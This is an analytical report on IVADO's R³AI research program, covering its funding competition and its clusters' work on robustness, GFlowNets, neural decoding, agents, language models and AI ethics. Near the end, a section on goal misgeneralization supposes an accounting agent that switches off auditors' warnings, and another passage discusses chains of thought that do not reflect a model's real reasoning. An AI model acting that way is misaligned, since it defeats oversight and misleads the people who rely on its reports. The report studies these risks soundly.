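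IVADO suggests teams of four to eight funded researchers, far fewer than the average of about 18 per cluster in 2024. Even 12 teams of eight would have only 96 members. Clusters can also no longer run their own small calls, such as the one for health systems that IVADO (2026) announced in March, with grants of up to C$25,000. Teams must define all their projects at the start, according to IVADO's answers to applicants. Both changes concentrate the money on people and plans that IVADO can assess in advance, but they make it harder for a cluster to respond to a new development in 2028.

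IVADO's guideline is to spend 78 per cent of the money on salaries and professional services and 10 per cent on equipment, including computers. A cluster with the full C$1.95 million would have about C$1.5 million for salaries and services and C$195,000 for equipment over three years. This split suits work that depends on students and postdocs, but a team that wanted to train large models would have to find most of its computing power elsewhere.

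### The scoring rules

The weights are almost the same at both stages. The last 20 per cent covers team and budget for letters of intent, and team, budget and implementation for full proposals.

| Criterion | Weight | What a full proposal needs |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific quality | 50% | A major problem, originality, sound methods, several disciplines, EDI throughout the research |
| Outcomes and impact | 30% | Likely benefits, including effects on underrepresented groups; plans to share results, involve users and train students |
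| Implementation, team and budget | 20% together | A feasible plan, a strong and diverse team, justified costs, other sources of money |
| Strategic fit | No weight | Alignment with R³AI's aims; collaborations, including with IVADO's established partners |

External experts score proposals on the weighted criteria. A committee of IVADO's scientific leadership and external experts separately judges strategic fit. IVADO's management makes the final decision. When it chooses which letters of intent go forward, it also considers how well the proposals complement each other.

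The published weights don't determine the result by themselves, because proposals are also judged on strategic fit, and IVADO does not explain how that judgment combines with the scores. Strategic fit could be a minimum requirement, or a reason to choose a proposal with 80 points over one with 85. Some discretion is unavoidable if the winners have to cover ten themes, because the ten highest-scoring proposals could easily include three on health and none on supply chains.

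The joint committee could also face conflicts of interest. Courville and Pal belong to IVADO's scientific leadership, and both co-led clusters in 2024, Courville in machine learning and Pal in safety. If their clusters have applied again, they or their close colleagues could be judging rival proposals. IVADO requires everyone who would receive funding to declare conflicts of interest, but its guidelines include no rule on when its own scientific directors must withdraw.

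### What the rules reward

Equity, diversity and inclusion (EDI) affects several parts of the score. Under scientific quality, teams have to show how they considered EDI at every stage of the research, for example by using representative samples or checking models for bias. Under impact, they have to discuss groups that face systemic barriers, and under team strength, they have to show diversity and an inclusive environment. Funded clusters report on EDI each year. IVADO has a practical reason for this emphasis because the federal fund requires every grant holder to maintain an equity plan with targets and checks the plan through annual reports.

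Applicants must also present strategies for complementary funding. IVADO doesn't require contributions from partners, but tells applicants that these may count in their favour. The weight IVADO gives to impact favours research with identifiable users, preferably ones who have already confirmed that they will take part.

Safety has no criterion of its own. It appears in the guidelines as one of several priorities from Canada's national AI strategy, *AI for All*, which the federal government released shortly before the competition opened. IVADO "particularly" encourages proposals that address one or more of these priorities:

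- safe, trustworthy and responsible AI;
- democracy and privacy;
- Indigenous leadership and participation in AI research;
- faster adoption of AI in sectors such as health, energy, transport, farming and manufacturing.

A team can follow this advice fully by helping factories adopt AI. IVADO also assigns no points to the list, so a proposal on safe AI gets no automatic advantage.

Suppose one team wants to predict overcrowding in emergency rooms, and another wants to detect when a language model is hiding its goals. Both could do equally well on scientific quality. On impact, the hospital team can name the nurses and managers who will use its tool, and show which patients now wait longest. The other team can name AI companies and regulators as users, but its main benefit is to prevent a harm that may never happen, and its effects on particular underrepresented groups are harder to describe.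 It can still claim a scientific impact, because IVADO gives better robustness and interpretability (methods for finding out how a model reaches its outputs) as an example of one, but it would probably have to work harder for the same score.

The requirement to cover every theme protects safety research better than the scoring does. Safety is one of the ten themes, so IVADO has to fund at least one cluster that includes it, however many strong health proposals it receives. But IVADO guarantees no minimum amount for any theme, and a cluster could combine safety with something else.

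The theme's name is also vague. In 2024 the cluster was called "AI Safety and Alignment". In the new guidelines it is just "safety", and in the English announcement of the competition IVADO calls it "Security", probably a loose translation of the French *sûreté*. IVADO does not define the word for applicants, so a project on protecting hospital software from hackers might qualify, even if it had nothing to do with the goals that AI systems pursue.

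### Reports and reviews

Funded clusters must send IVADO progress reports after the first and second years and a final report at the end. IVADO will release the second and third years' money only if it approves the latest report and the cluster has spent at least 70 per cent of the previous year's budget. The spending rule discourages teams from holding on to money, but it could also penalize a team that waited to hire the right postdoc. IVADO says it will judge recruitment delays case by case.

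These reports go to IVADO, and the public sees much less. The latest public impact report seems to be the one for 2023–2024, which IVADO published in February 2025, according to its *A Year of Growth and Collaboration* (2025). It contains many activity figures and success stories, but it came out only months after the clusters started, too early to include their results.

Outside experts assessed R³AI as a proposal, before IVADO had spent any of the money. According to the Canada First Research Excellence Fund's *2022 Competition*, 33 institutions sent letters of intent requesting a total of C$3.5 billion, and a panel of Canadian and international experts reviewed them. The fund invited 26 to submit full proposals, and R³AI was one of the 11 initiatives that won grants.

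No independent audit or evaluation of R³AI seems to be public. Two 2021 reports, the Canada First Research Excellence Fund's *Evaluation of the Canada First Research Excellence Program (CFREF)* and the Social Sciences and Humanities Research Council's *Audit of Canada First Research Excellence Fund*, cover the federal fund as a whole and predate the R³AI grant. The fund's staff also periodically check the finances of universities that hold grants, mainly to see whether they follow the rules and keep proper controls.

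The federal fund reviews each grant in its fourth year, and this midterm review is the best opportunity for an outside judgment. R³AI's fourth year, counted from the award in April 2023, ends in April 2027. No review has appeared so far, and IVADO may well choose the next clusters before one does.

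## Machine-learning research on robustness and reasoning

Of the ten research clusters, R1 (neuroscience), R2 (machine learning in general) and R3 (language) work most directly on machine learning for robustness and reasoning. They have moved somewhat away from the collaboration with cognitive neuroscientists that the universities proposed to the Canada First Research Excellence Fund, probably because large language models changed the field while IVADO was setting up the clusters.

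### When a model meets new conditions

Each example in a model's training data pairs an input x, such as a chest scan, with a correct answer y, such as the diagnosis. A loss function ℓ measures how wrong the model's answer is. If P is the probability distribution that produces the examples, the expected loss of a model f is its average loss over examples from P:

L(f, P) = E[ℓ(f(x), y)], with (x, y) drawn from P

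Engineers choose the model f to make this number low under the training distribution, P_train. People then use the model under a deployment distribution, P_deploy, which may differ. In an out-of-distribution failure, L(f, P_train) is low but L(f, P_deploy) is high.

Suppose a hospital wants a model that detects pneumonia. A shadow on the lung matches the true diagnosis in 90 per cent of its scans. Staff also wheel a portable scanner to the bedsides of the sickest patients, and this scanner leaves a small mark on the image. The presence or absence of the mark matches the diagnosis in 98 per cent of scans. A second hospital uses portable scanners for everyone, and half of its patients have pneumonia. If a wrong answer counts as a loss of 1 and a right answer as 0, the expected losses are:

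| Model | Training hospital | Second hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Looks for the shadow | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Looks for the mark | 0.02 | 0.50 |

Ordinary training favours the second model because its error rate on the training scans is 0.02, lower than the first model's 0.10. The second model makes about 20 mistakes per 1,000 scans at the first hospital and 500 at the second. The usual check, a test on scans that the engineers set aside before training, would not reveal the problem if those scans also came from the first hospital.

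No model can do well under every possible deployment distribution. If a hospital recorded all its diagnoses the wrong way round, even a shadow on a scan that indicates disease would mislead the model. Building a robust model therefore requires assuming that something stays the same between training and use. Researchers disagree about what to assume and whether to build the assumption into the model.

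### The causal and modular hypothesis

Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues had proposed an answer before the R³AI application, which is that causal mechanisms stay the same more often than correlations do. Schölkopf, Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2021), a group that included Bengio, set out the idea in *Toward Causal Representation Learning*. In the hospital example, the illness causes the shadow, and the illness together with the staff's habits causes the mark. The joint distribution then splits into one factor for each mechanism, where the vertical bar means "given":

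P(illness, shadow, mark) = P(illness) × P(shadow | illness) × P(mark | illness)

When the hospital changes its scanners, only the last factor changes. Lungs still look the way they did, so P(shadow | illness) is the same. Schölkopf and colleagues conjectured that most real changes likewise alter only a few mechanisms at a time. A modular model, with a separate part for each mechanism, would have to relearn only the affected parts, while a model that mixed the mechanisms together might have to relearn everything.

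Goyal and Bengio (2022) connected this to the brain in *Inductive Biases for Deep Learning of Higher-Level Cognition*. An inductive bias is an assumption that makes a learning system prefer some solutions to others. They argued that conscious, deliberate thought deals with a few abstract variables at once and recombines pieces of existing knowledge. Someone who moves from Montreal to London has to learn to drive on the left but doesn't have to relearn how to brake. They wanted to build these features of thought into neural networks as inductive biases.

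The hypothesis is plausible but has serious difficulties. A scan is a grid of pixels with no labels for the shadow or the mark, so the system has to discover the variables as well as the links between them. Data from one hospital isn't enough to tell which feature is accidental, so the system also needs data from other hospitals, an experiment or a hint from someone who knows about scanners. Causal mechanisms can also change, as when a new strain of a disease produces different shadows.

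There was also little practical evidence for it when IVADO applied for the grant. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2021) compared ordinary training with methods designed to generalize to new conditions, including some that look for stable relationships. On a set of image-recognition tests, ordinary training did about as well as the special methods once both were carefully tuned. Meanwhile, developers of large language models relied mainly on scale. A model trained on scans from a thousand hospitals gains little by relying on one hospital's scanner mark, and fewer hospitals will be new to it.

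Later evidence on built-in structure is mixed, and some of it comes from IVADO's own researchers. Chua (2026), in *Rethinking AI Reasoning through the Lens of Human Cognition*, summarized the talks at an IVADO workshop in January 2026. Taylor Webb, of Université de Montréal, had examined the internal circuits of language models such as Llama 3 and found parts that carry out something like symbolic processing, which nobody had designed them to do. Some parts represent the abstract pattern in a sequence, others continue the pattern, and others retrieve the word that fits it. But transformers (the type of network behind most language models) that Laura Ruis of MIT trained from scratch did not discover hidden planning strategies by themselves, although they could learn to use them when the training included them.

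Webb's result counts against the claim that researchers must build reasoning structures in by hand, but it doesn't show that the structures that emerge will work in new conditions. Najoung Kim of Boston University argued at the same workshop that they often don't, and that researchers should instill more of the structure of classical computation, in which a system can combine known parts into new wholes by following rules.

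### GFlowNets

A model that reasons about causes will often find more than one explanation that fits the evidence. One of the Montreal group's main tools for handling this is the generative flow network, or GFlowNet, which builds objects piece by piece and aims to produce each one with a probability proportional to its score. The objects can be causal explanations, but they can also be molecules, which is why drug researchers use the method. *Flow Network based Generative Models for Non-Iterative Diverse Candidate Generation* (2021), by Emmanuel Bengio, Jain, Korablyov and colleagues, introduced GFlowNets two years before the R³AI grant. The co-authors included Yoshua Bengio and Doina Precup, who now co-leads R2.

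A GFlowNet works like this:

1. It starts with an empty object.
2. It adds a piece, using a neural network to set the probability of each possible action.
3. It repeats this until the object x is complete.
4. A reward function gives x a positive score, R(x).
5. Training adjusts the network until the probability of ending with x is P(x) = R(x)/Z, where Z is the sum of the rewards of all possible objects.

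The last step looks impossible when there are billions of objects, because nobody can add up all their rewards to get Z. Malkin, Jain, Bengio and colleagues proposed a way round this in *Trajectory balance* (2022). The network treats Z as one more number to learn, and training pushes every complete route from the empty object to a finished one towards this condition:

Z × P_F(route) = R(x) × P_B(route)

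P_F(route) is the product of the probabilities of the actions along the route. P_B(route) is the backward probability, meaning the probability that a given finished object was built by that route. The backward probabilities of all the routes to x add up to 1, so if the condition holds for every route, summing it over the routes to x gives the target, Z × P(x) = R(x).

Suppose a bakery's bread keeps burning and there are three possible explanations. A broken thermostat has a reward of 6, a wrong oven setting has a reward of 3, and a faulty timer has a reward of 1, so Z is 10. The GFlowNet first chooses between the oven and the timer. If it chooses the oven, it then chooses between the thermostat and the setting. Only one sequence of choices leads to each explanation, so P_B is always 1.

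| Explanation | Reward | Action probabilities after training | Z × P_F | Final probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broken thermostat | 6 | 0.9 × 2/3 | 6 | 0.6 |
| Wrong setting | 3 | 0.9 × 1/3 | 3 | 0.3 |
| Faulty timer | 1 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 |

Before training, the network might give every choice an equal chance. Even with the correct Z of 10, the timer route would then give 10 × 0.5 = 5, above its reward of 1, and the thermostat route would give 10 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 2.5, below its reward of 6. Training would make the timer route less likely and the thermostat route more likely.

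The backward probabilities matter when the order of the steps can vary. If a chemist can attach two groups to a molecule in either order, two routes lead to the same product. With a P_B of one half for each route, a reward of 6 splits into 3 and 3, so the GFlowNet does not make the product twice as often just because there are two ways to make it.

An ordinary optimizer would pick the explanation with the highest reward, the broken thermostat, every time. If the rewards reflect how plausible the explanations are, it would be wrong in 40 per cent of such cases, and its output would not indicate any uncertainty. The GFlowNet would propose the timer about once in ten tries. This is useful if a faulty timer could also start a fire, because the baker should check it even though it is the least likely cause.

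A GFlowNet's samples reflect the real probabilities of explanations only if its reward is the right one. In Bayesian statistics, the plausibility of an explanation after seeing the data is proportional to its plausibility beforehand multiplied by how well it predicts the data. If the reward is that product, the GFlowNet samples explanations from the posterior distribution. It can still miss a good explanation that it never happens to build during training, and it can't propose one that its actions can't build.

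The safety cluster planned to use GFlowNets in this way. In IVADO's *R3AI Research Regroupements Forum* (2024), slides from an October meeting of all ten clusters, the safety cluster's researchers asked how to be Bayesian about the several causal explanations that usually fit an AI system's behaviour. They also asked whether GFlowNets could sample symbolic models of the world "in a way that will scale", so they had not yet solved the scaling problem.

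### R1: from conscious processing to neural data

R1 was well suited to testing the brain-inspired half of the hypothesis. In its original mandate, IVADO asked the cluster to formalize the functions of conscious processing, which it listed as generalization to new contexts, knowledge representation and causal reasoning, and metacognition (thinking about one's own thoughts). The resulting algorithms would advance AI, and neuroscientists could test the theories behind them.

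By October 2024 the cluster's main goal was to develop "the world's first multimodal foundation model for neuroscience". Such a model would learn from many kinds of data, including electrical recordings, brain scans, body movements, test scores and genetic information. Researchers could then adapt it to particular uses. IVADO mentions detecting sleep disorders, predicting how well an epilepsy treatment will work and diagnosing mental health disorders.

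This nearly reverses the original plan, which was to use neuroscience to improve AI. Part of that aim survives in the cluster's second line of research, which looks for inductive biases that reduce the amount of neural data a model needs. IVADO suggests that a bias that works may reveal something about the brain and so help researchers build more brain-like models. Comparisons between people and machines have also continued. Karim Jerbi, one of R1's leaders, told the January 2026 workshop about a study of creativity in 100,000 people, in which recent language models beat the average participant on some measures.

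The change is reasonable because individual neuroscience datasets are small and differ in format, and few neuroscience laboratories know how to train large networks. But the cluster is now less likely to find out whether brain-inspired AI is more robust, which was the program's main scientific hypothesis.

The multimodal model seems some way from completion. In September 2026, IVADO (2026) announced R1's first open call for projects, with up to C$25,000 for each. IVADO was still seeking basic components, such as modules that convert different kinds of recordings into a form a model can read, and simulated data for checking trained models. Winners have until 31 March 2027 to finish.

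The cluster's members have made more progress with single types of data. *Generalizable, real-time neural decoding with hybrid state-space models* (Ryoo, Krishna and colleagues, 2025) presents POSSM, a system that decodes movement or speech from the firing of neurons. Guillaume Lajoie and Matthew Perich, who lead one of R1's six projects, are the paper's senior authors. Neural decoding is a good test of robustness because no neuron in one animal has an exact counterpart in another, so each new animal gives the decoder a new distribution of data.

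POSSM represents each spike (a neuron's brief electrical pulse) by which neuron fired and when. Every 50 milliseconds it compresses the latest spikes into one list of numbers and uses that list to update a running memory, from which it predicts the movement. Because it doesn't reprocess the past second of activity at each update, it is up to nine times faster on a graphics processor than comparable transformers. On an ordinary processor, each update takes about 2.4 to 5.7 milliseconds, within the roughly 10-millisecond limit for brain-computer interfaces.

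The researchers pretrained the system on 140 recording sessions from monkeys reaching for targets, with 24,504 neural units and more than 150 million spikes. They then tested it on a monkey not included in the pretraining data and on data from another source. The table gives the best result among the versions of POSSM for each kind of training. The scores are R² values, where 1 means a perfect prediction.

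| Test | Trained only on the new data | Pretrained; learned only the new neurons and session | Pretrained; retrained in full |
|---|---|---|---|
| New monkey, fixed targets | 0.886 | 0.874 | 0.907 |
| New monkey, random targets | 0.769 | 0.752 | 0.772 |
| New dataset | 0.835 | 0.801 | 0.870 |

Pretraining helped on all three tests, but only when the researchers then retrained the whole model. With the lighter adjustment, which typically changes less than 1 per cent of the parameters, POSSM did slightly worse than a version that had never seen the other monkeys. But it has an advantage when new data are scarce. So POSSM adapts well to new conditions, which is a weaker property than working in them from the start.

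The most surprising result was that pretraining on monkeys alone improved the recognition of letters a person imagined writing by hand, raising the best accuracy from 95.8 to 97.7 per cent. The gain is smaller than the standard deviation in accuracy, which was about 3 percentage points, and all the data came from one participant. On another person's attempted speech, POSSM got 27.3 per cent of speech sounds wrong, against 30.1 per cent for the best of the other networks. Ryoo and colleagues ran all these tests on stored recordings, so they have not yet shown that a person can control a device with the system.

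Lajoie acknowledges support from IVADO and the Canada First Research Excellence Fund. The money could have come from R³AI or from IVADO's earlier grant from the same fund, but R³AI is more likely because the paper dates from June 2025 and is on the subject of his R1 project. Other researchers have already used POSSM as a baseline in *BrainWideBench* (2026), a set of tests for models of activity across many brain regions. Their modified version reads recordings both forwards and backwards, so it gives up the real-time design.

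### R2: agents among other agents

R2's original mandate covered learning algorithms, deep learning and decisions under uncertainty, as well as helping the other clusters with their problems. At the October 2024 forum, its leaders announced a narrower main goal of developing AI agents that can deal with people and other agents. They pointed to a gap between high scores on perception tests and the ability to act sensibly in the real world, and said that agents based on language models were not yet reliable enough to act for people or companies.

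The cluster's projects shifted quickly toward interaction between agents or models. Of the seven projects IVADO lists for 2024–25, three are about such interaction. The other four include a robotics project, a study of whether language models can build good models of the world, and work by Tal Arbel and colleagues on causal models of how medical images change over time. All eleven projects for 2025–26 involve interaction, on subjects including air traffic control, panels of AI forecasters, and games in which a player doesn't know who its teammates are.

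Robustness is a harder problem when a model deals with other agents, because they react to it, whereas a new hospital scanner doesn't react to the model that reads its images. The deployment distribution P_deploy then depends on the model f. Suppose a shopping agent always accepts a seller's third offer. It may get good prices at first, but once sellers' agents learn the habit they will start higher, and its own behaviour will have made its training data out of date. One of the 2025–26 projects, by Simon Lacoste-Julien and Aaron Courville, deals with "performative prediction", in which predictions change what they predict.

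R2 focuses on general-sum games, in which the players' interests partly conflict and partly coincide, like those of a buyer and a seller. One of its methods is opponent shaping, in which an agent considers how its actions will change what the others learn. It may therefore refuse a bad deal to teach its opponent not to offer another. The cluster's leaders want agents to cooperate without letting others exploit them. Some of R2's work on negotiation and web agents overlaps with that of the safety cluster, and the two clusters share several members.

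The R2 cluster still plans to work on causal reasoning as one of several ways to improve an agent's model of the world, but no longer organizes its research around that topic.

### R3: modules and outside memory

The modular part of the original hypothesis has survived best in R3. IVADO first asked this cluster for more structured language systems, made of pieces of knowledge that a system could recombine. It also wanted AI subject to moral principles "in the spirit of Asimov's Laws of Robotics", but the cluster's published objectives no longer include those principles.

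A standard language model stores knowledge in its parameters, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. IVADO (2025) says in its call for projects that storing knowledge this way leads to invented facts, outdated answers, results that are hard to interpret and the need for periodic retraining. R3 studies "non-parametric" models, which retrieve facts from an outside source. If a city elects a new mayor, someone can correct one entry in a database, and a reader can check which entry the model used. The model can still misinterpret the entry or fail to use it, so R3 also studies when a model should rely on its parameters and when it should rely on the database.

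Another group works on modular language models, which divide a task between specialized models, tools and databases. IVADO expects this to help small companies, which could build one good module without paying to train a whole model. A module is also easier to inspect than a whole network, but that helps only if errors arise inside the modules rather than in how the system combines them. Gilles Pesant and Amal Zouaq are working on a related idea, in which the system can choose only words that keep its answer within set constraints.

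R3 also studies how models adapt to new fields, cultures and languages. In one study on this topic, Firas Saidani and colleagues adapted three language models to Québec French using a very small dataset and changing only about 1 per cent of the parameters. The models improved on tests of the dialect and lost little on tests of standard French, though the gains depended heavily on which texts the researchers used. The subject closely matches that of an R3 project on language varieties led by Richard Khoury and Leila Kosseim, but this doesn't establish who funded the study. Sarath Chandar, another R3 member, supervises a project on models that keep learning as their data change. IVADO says these models should also stay robust when the distribution shifts.

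Other R3 researchers work on Indigenous languages and languages with few digital texts, including Chuj, a Mayan language. In IVADO's *Making invisible languages exist* (2026), David Adelani and Marie Maltais argue that communities should be able to design tools for their languages to meet their own needs, and decide how to use them. They aim partly to improve technical robustness, since most models do badly in these languages, but their goal also falls under what IVADO calls responsible AI.

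The 2025 call offered small sums for at most four new one-year R3 projects, up to C$25,000 each. IVADO (2025) let teams choose from five themes, including "LLM Interpretability and Safety".

### Have reasoning models answered the complaint?

In February 2024, IVADO wrote that AI could not understand the world or explain its decisions. That September, OpenAI released o1, the first well-known reasoning model. Developers train such models, largely by reinforcement learning, to write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before answering. A few weeks later, slides from R³AI's safety cluster included the question of what its researchers could learn from o1.

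Reasoning models now solve difficult problems in mathematics and programming, many of which they can't simply have memorized. The complaint that AI cannot reason is out of date as a description of what it can do. The program had proposed systems that imitate the brain or contain separate causal modules, but as far as their developers have disclosed, reasoning models are large general-purpose networks with extra training. IVADO takes the rise of foundation models as confirmation of its vision, but their success has so far given little support to this part of it.

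A more careful version of the complaint, that the reasoning is narrow and unlike a person's, is harder to dismiss. IVADO devoted a three-month series of events to the subject in early 2026. According to IVADO's *Computational Ingredients of Reasoning*, it brought AI researchers together with neuroscientists, philosophers and social scientists, which is close to the collaboration that the grant abstract had promised. Chua reports several doubts from its first workshop:

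- Alison Gopnik, a psychologist at Berkeley, said that four-year-olds form sophisticated causal models of the world, while language models still struggle to learn causes.
- Subbarao Kambhampati of Arizona State University said that reasoning models plan better than earlier ones but still have trouble generalizing.
- Noah Goodman of Stanford found that chains of thought wander more than human reasoning, in which people often search in a definite direction and go back when they get stuck.

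Chua's summaries contain few numbers, and the speakers described models that existed by January 2026. Developers have since released stronger ones, so the point about planning in particular may not hold for the best current systems. Differences from human reasoning are also not necessarily faults, since a calculator does arithmetic quite differently from a child but more accurately.

The complaint about explanation has held up better. Reasoning models produce pages of apparent reasons, but at the workshop Ivan Titov of the University of Edinburgh presented evidence that a chain of thought does not always reflect how the model reached its answer, even when the answer is correct. Kambhampati raised the possibility that the intermediate words improve accuracy without being real steps of reasoning. Users can read the full chains of thought of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, and researchers have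 used them to study the effects of longer thinking, among other things, according to an abstract in Mila's *Austin Kraft*.

IVADO reported that Bengio criticized "inscrutable black boxes" at the program's launch. A reasoning model is still one if its written reasons are not the ones that produced its answer. Titov mentioned a possible remedy, which is to give the system that scores a model during training the model's chain of thought as well as its answer. This might make the two agree more often, but it could also train the model to write whatever reasons score well.

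### Competent systems with the wrong goal

Even complete success at robustness would not solve the safety problem of goal misgeneralization, in which a system remains competent in new conditions but pursues a goal its designers did not intend. Langosco, Koch, Sharkey and colleagues demonstrated this in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), using the video game CoinRun, in which an agent runs and jumps past obstacles and gets a reward for reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the far right end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agent still avoided the obstacles skilfully, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end.

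The reward was correct throughout, so checking it would not have helped. "Reach the coin" and "reach the right-hand end" earned the same reward in every training level, so nothing in training could favour the intended goal. A badly chosen reward is a different problem, and was closer to the subject of R2's first-year project on "task misspecification".

The cause is the same as in the pneumonia example: two features that agreed in training no longer agree. The pneumonia model loses its ability to detect pneumonia in the second hospital, and doctors would soon notice that half its answers were wrong, but the CoinRun agent can still navigate levels and goes to the wrong place. If engineers made the agent more robust in the ordinary sense, so that it could handle new obstacles and unfamiliar levels, it would reach the wrong place more reliably.

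This is harmless in a game, but an agent that manages a company's accounts might learn to keep the auditors' warnings at zero, because in training the only way to do that was to keep honest books. If it had access to the warning system, it could switch the warnings off. A less capable agent would probably fail to do so.

Designers can vary the training conditions so that the two goals require different behavior, for example by moving the coin around. This works for differences they think of in advance. Interpretability research could help with the others if it showed which goal a network had learned. A third possibility is to apply the Bayesian approach behind GFlowNets to goals instead of explanations. An agent could give equal probability to two hypotheses, that its goal is the coin and that its goal is the right-hand end of the level. When it first saw a coin in the middle of a level,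 the hypotheses would imply different moves, and it could stop and ask. The right goal would have to be among its hypotheses, though, and the agent would have to act on the answer.

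## Research on ethics, governance and adoption

Clusters R4 (implementation science and responsible governance) and R5 (ethics, EDI and Indigenous engagement) study the managers who buy AI systems, the employees who work with them and the members of the public whom the systems assess incorrectly. R4 works mostly with organizations, and R5 more with groups that AI could harm or leave out.

IVADO originally asked the R4 cluster to involve marginalized groups in the design of AI, find governance models that avoid concentration of power, study why people adopt AI, and develop methods for building trustworthy applications. It also wanted norms that would help democratic societies withstand "increasingly powerful AI". The cluster now has two lines of research. The first, governance, covers law, ethics and democracy, including rules for frontier models (the most capable general-purpose systems).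 The second, implementation, covers the skills and tools that organizations need. IVADO lists 14 projects, of which five are on governance, eight on implementation and one on both. They include studies of machine translation in newsrooms, an AI model in radiation oncology, and AI lie detectors that may reinforce prejudice.

R5's mandate is to do its own research and to supply its findings to the other clusters. Its three lines of research are the future course of AI in society; power and digital sovereignty; and the ethical foundations and responsible use of AI. It is also responsible for engaging First Peoples and marginalized groups, and publishes a monthly newsletter in French on new ethical problems. The cluster started with seven projects in October 2024, and IVADO now lists 12, on subjects from smart homes for older people to the representation of women in AI laboratories.

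Both clusters give small grants to newcomers. For R5, IVADO's *Call for Participation* (2025) offered professors at Quebec universities up to C$40,000 per project for one year, with no renewal. This was R5's second call; the first, which IVADO (2025) announced in French, had the same limit and closed in April 2025. For R4, IVADO's *Call for Participation* (2025) offered a total of C$100,000 for up to four one-year projects and accepted applicants from any Canadian university. Both calls required a lead researcher from outside IVADO's clusters. IVADO's *Research Scholarships* (2025) also lists one-year R5 scholarships of C$10,000 for doctoral students and C$5,000 for master's students. Grants of this size can pay for a survey, a case study or a prototype, but not for a multi-year study of an AI system in several hospitals.

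### Protective optimization technologies

R5 has a project on protective optimization technologies, which let people counter an algorithm's effects from outside, without help from the company that runs it. Overdorf, Kulynych and colleagues introduced the term in *POTs* (2018). Ulrich Aïvodji, a computer scientist at the engineering school ÉTS Montréal, leads the project with Annie Pullen Sansfaçon of Université de Montréal. According to ÉTS's *Ulrich Aïvodji*, Meghana Bhange is developing such tools under the supervision of Aïvodji and Elliot Creager of the University of Waterloo.

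In *Test-Time Collective Action*, Bhange, Aïvodji and Creager (2026) asked whether users can correct an image classifier that works badly for their group. Their example is a photo-sharing site that tags pictures automatically and uses the tags for search. If the site keeps tagging some users' photos wrongly, fewer people find those photos. The paper's acknowledgements name an R³AI grant to Aïvodji.

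The method has four steps:

1. Users pool their queries. They send public images to the site and record the probability it gives each possible label.
2. They train five neural networks, called proxies, to imitate those answers, including the mistakes.
3. For each label y that the site often misses, they use the proxies to find one pattern, δ, that makes images of that kind easier to recognize.
4. Members add the pattern to their own photos before uploading them.

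In the third step, the users choose the δ that minimizes

E[ℓ(f_proxy(x + δ), y)], with no pixel changed by more than ε

Here x is an image that the site labelled y, f_proxy is the average answer of the five proxies, and ℓ is the loss. The limit ε was about 3 per cent of the full brightness range for small photographs and 12 per cent for faces. The pattern pushes the classifier towards the right answer, whereas attackers use nearly the same technique to make classifiers fail.

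Bhange and colleagues compared pooling with a method in which each user adjusts a single image by trial and error. The table shows results for 1,000 simulated users in the ten classes, out of 100, that the classifier handled worst.

| Query limit per user | Accuracy alone | Accuracy with pooling | Total queries alone | Total queries with pooling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 55.1% | 57.1% | 91,817 | 500 |
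| 700 | 64.0% | 68.9% | 574,971 | 1,869 |
| 2,500 | 82.2% | 82.3% | 1,508,935 | 14,293 |
| 8,000 | 97.9% | 83.0% | 2,303,648 | 22,000 |

At the lowest query limit, five people could collect enough answers to help all 1,000. Pooling needs few contributors because everyone can reuse the pattern, including people who contributed nothing. But its success rate levels off at about 83 per cent, since one pattern has to suit every image in a class, while a person working alone can keep adjusting one photo until the site classifies it correctly. Part of the group's advantage comes from being compared with an inefficient solo method. Against a more efficient one, with a limit of 500 queries, the group needed 37 members to do better, instead of three.

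The experiments used standard image collections and involved no real users or commercial platforms. The simulated site showed its full list of probabilities, whereas a real one might show only a tag. The simulated users also had images from the same source as the site's training data. If the company updates its model, the group may have to start again.

A deeper limitation is that users must already know the right label to choose a pattern, so they are in effect telling the classifier the answer. This matters little for a holiday photo but more for an age check, where some users would like to give the wrong answer. In tests where the classifier had to identify gender from faces, patterns produced their target label on nearly 100 per cent of the faces they were meant for, but also on 65 to 85 per cent of the others. A company would have good reason to block such a tool. Bhange and colleagues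 tested one defence, training the classifier to tolerate random noise. It weakened the correction but also made the classifier less accurate for the group that needed help.

### When privacy weakens collective action

Users can also try to change what a model learns. Solanki, Bhange and colleagues (2025), in *Crowding Out the Noise*, give the example of job applicants who all put the same formatting tag in their résumés so that a skills-profiling system learns to associate it with "Python Developer". They asked what happens to such a campaign if the company trains its model with differential privacy, which mathematically guarantees a limit on how much any one person's data can affect the result.

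Each training example pulls the model's parameters in some direction. If a group controls a share α of the data, it first has to cancel the pull of everyone else, so each member must pull harder than the average outsider by a factor of

(1 − α) / α

Members of a group with 10 per cent of the data must each have nine times an ordinary person's influence on training before the group can start moving the model in the direction it wants. For a group with 25 per cent, the figure is three times. Differentially private training caps each person's influence and then adds random noise. If the cap is close to an ordinary person's influence, members of a small group can't reach the required level.

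Solanki and colleagues derived lower bounds on a group's success and tested the idea on several datasets. Stronger privacy reduced the group's influence, but a group could still succeed under strict privacy in some conditions. Their theory favors the group by assuming that it can adapt its data at every training step, so real campaigns would probably be less successful.

NIST lists both privacy and fairness as characteristics of trustworthy AI, but in this paper protecting privacy removes one way to demand fairness. A regulator who requires differential privacy might therefore also need to give people another way to challenge a model, such as a right to complain. The three people who wrote *Test-Time Collective Action* are among this paper's four authors, so support from R³AI is plausible but not established.

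### Checking fairness and software quality

Aïvodji, who belongs to both clusters, has also studied how companies could deceive auditors. *Fairwashing*, a paper from before R³AI that is summarized in Mila's *Ulrich Aivodji*, describes how to make an unfair model look fair. Its tool, LaundryML, searches for a short list of rules that matches most of the model's decisions but discriminates less than the model. A bank could show such a list to a regulator as the explanation of its lending decisions. The list would match most of those decisions but leave out many of the unfair ones.

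The tool found rule lists that closely matched the original models but were considerably less unfair. This seriously weakens the idea that explainable AI will expose discrimination. Auditors should test the original models' decisions, preferably on cases the company did not choose.

A related paper on the same page, *Model Stealing Through the Lens of Model Multiplicity*, shows that several imitations of a model can copy it equally well overall but differ significantly in fairness. An auditor who studies an imitation because the company won't give access to the original could therefore misjudge the original's fairness. The photo-tagging method also relies on imitations, so it has the same risk, although using five of them probably reduces it.

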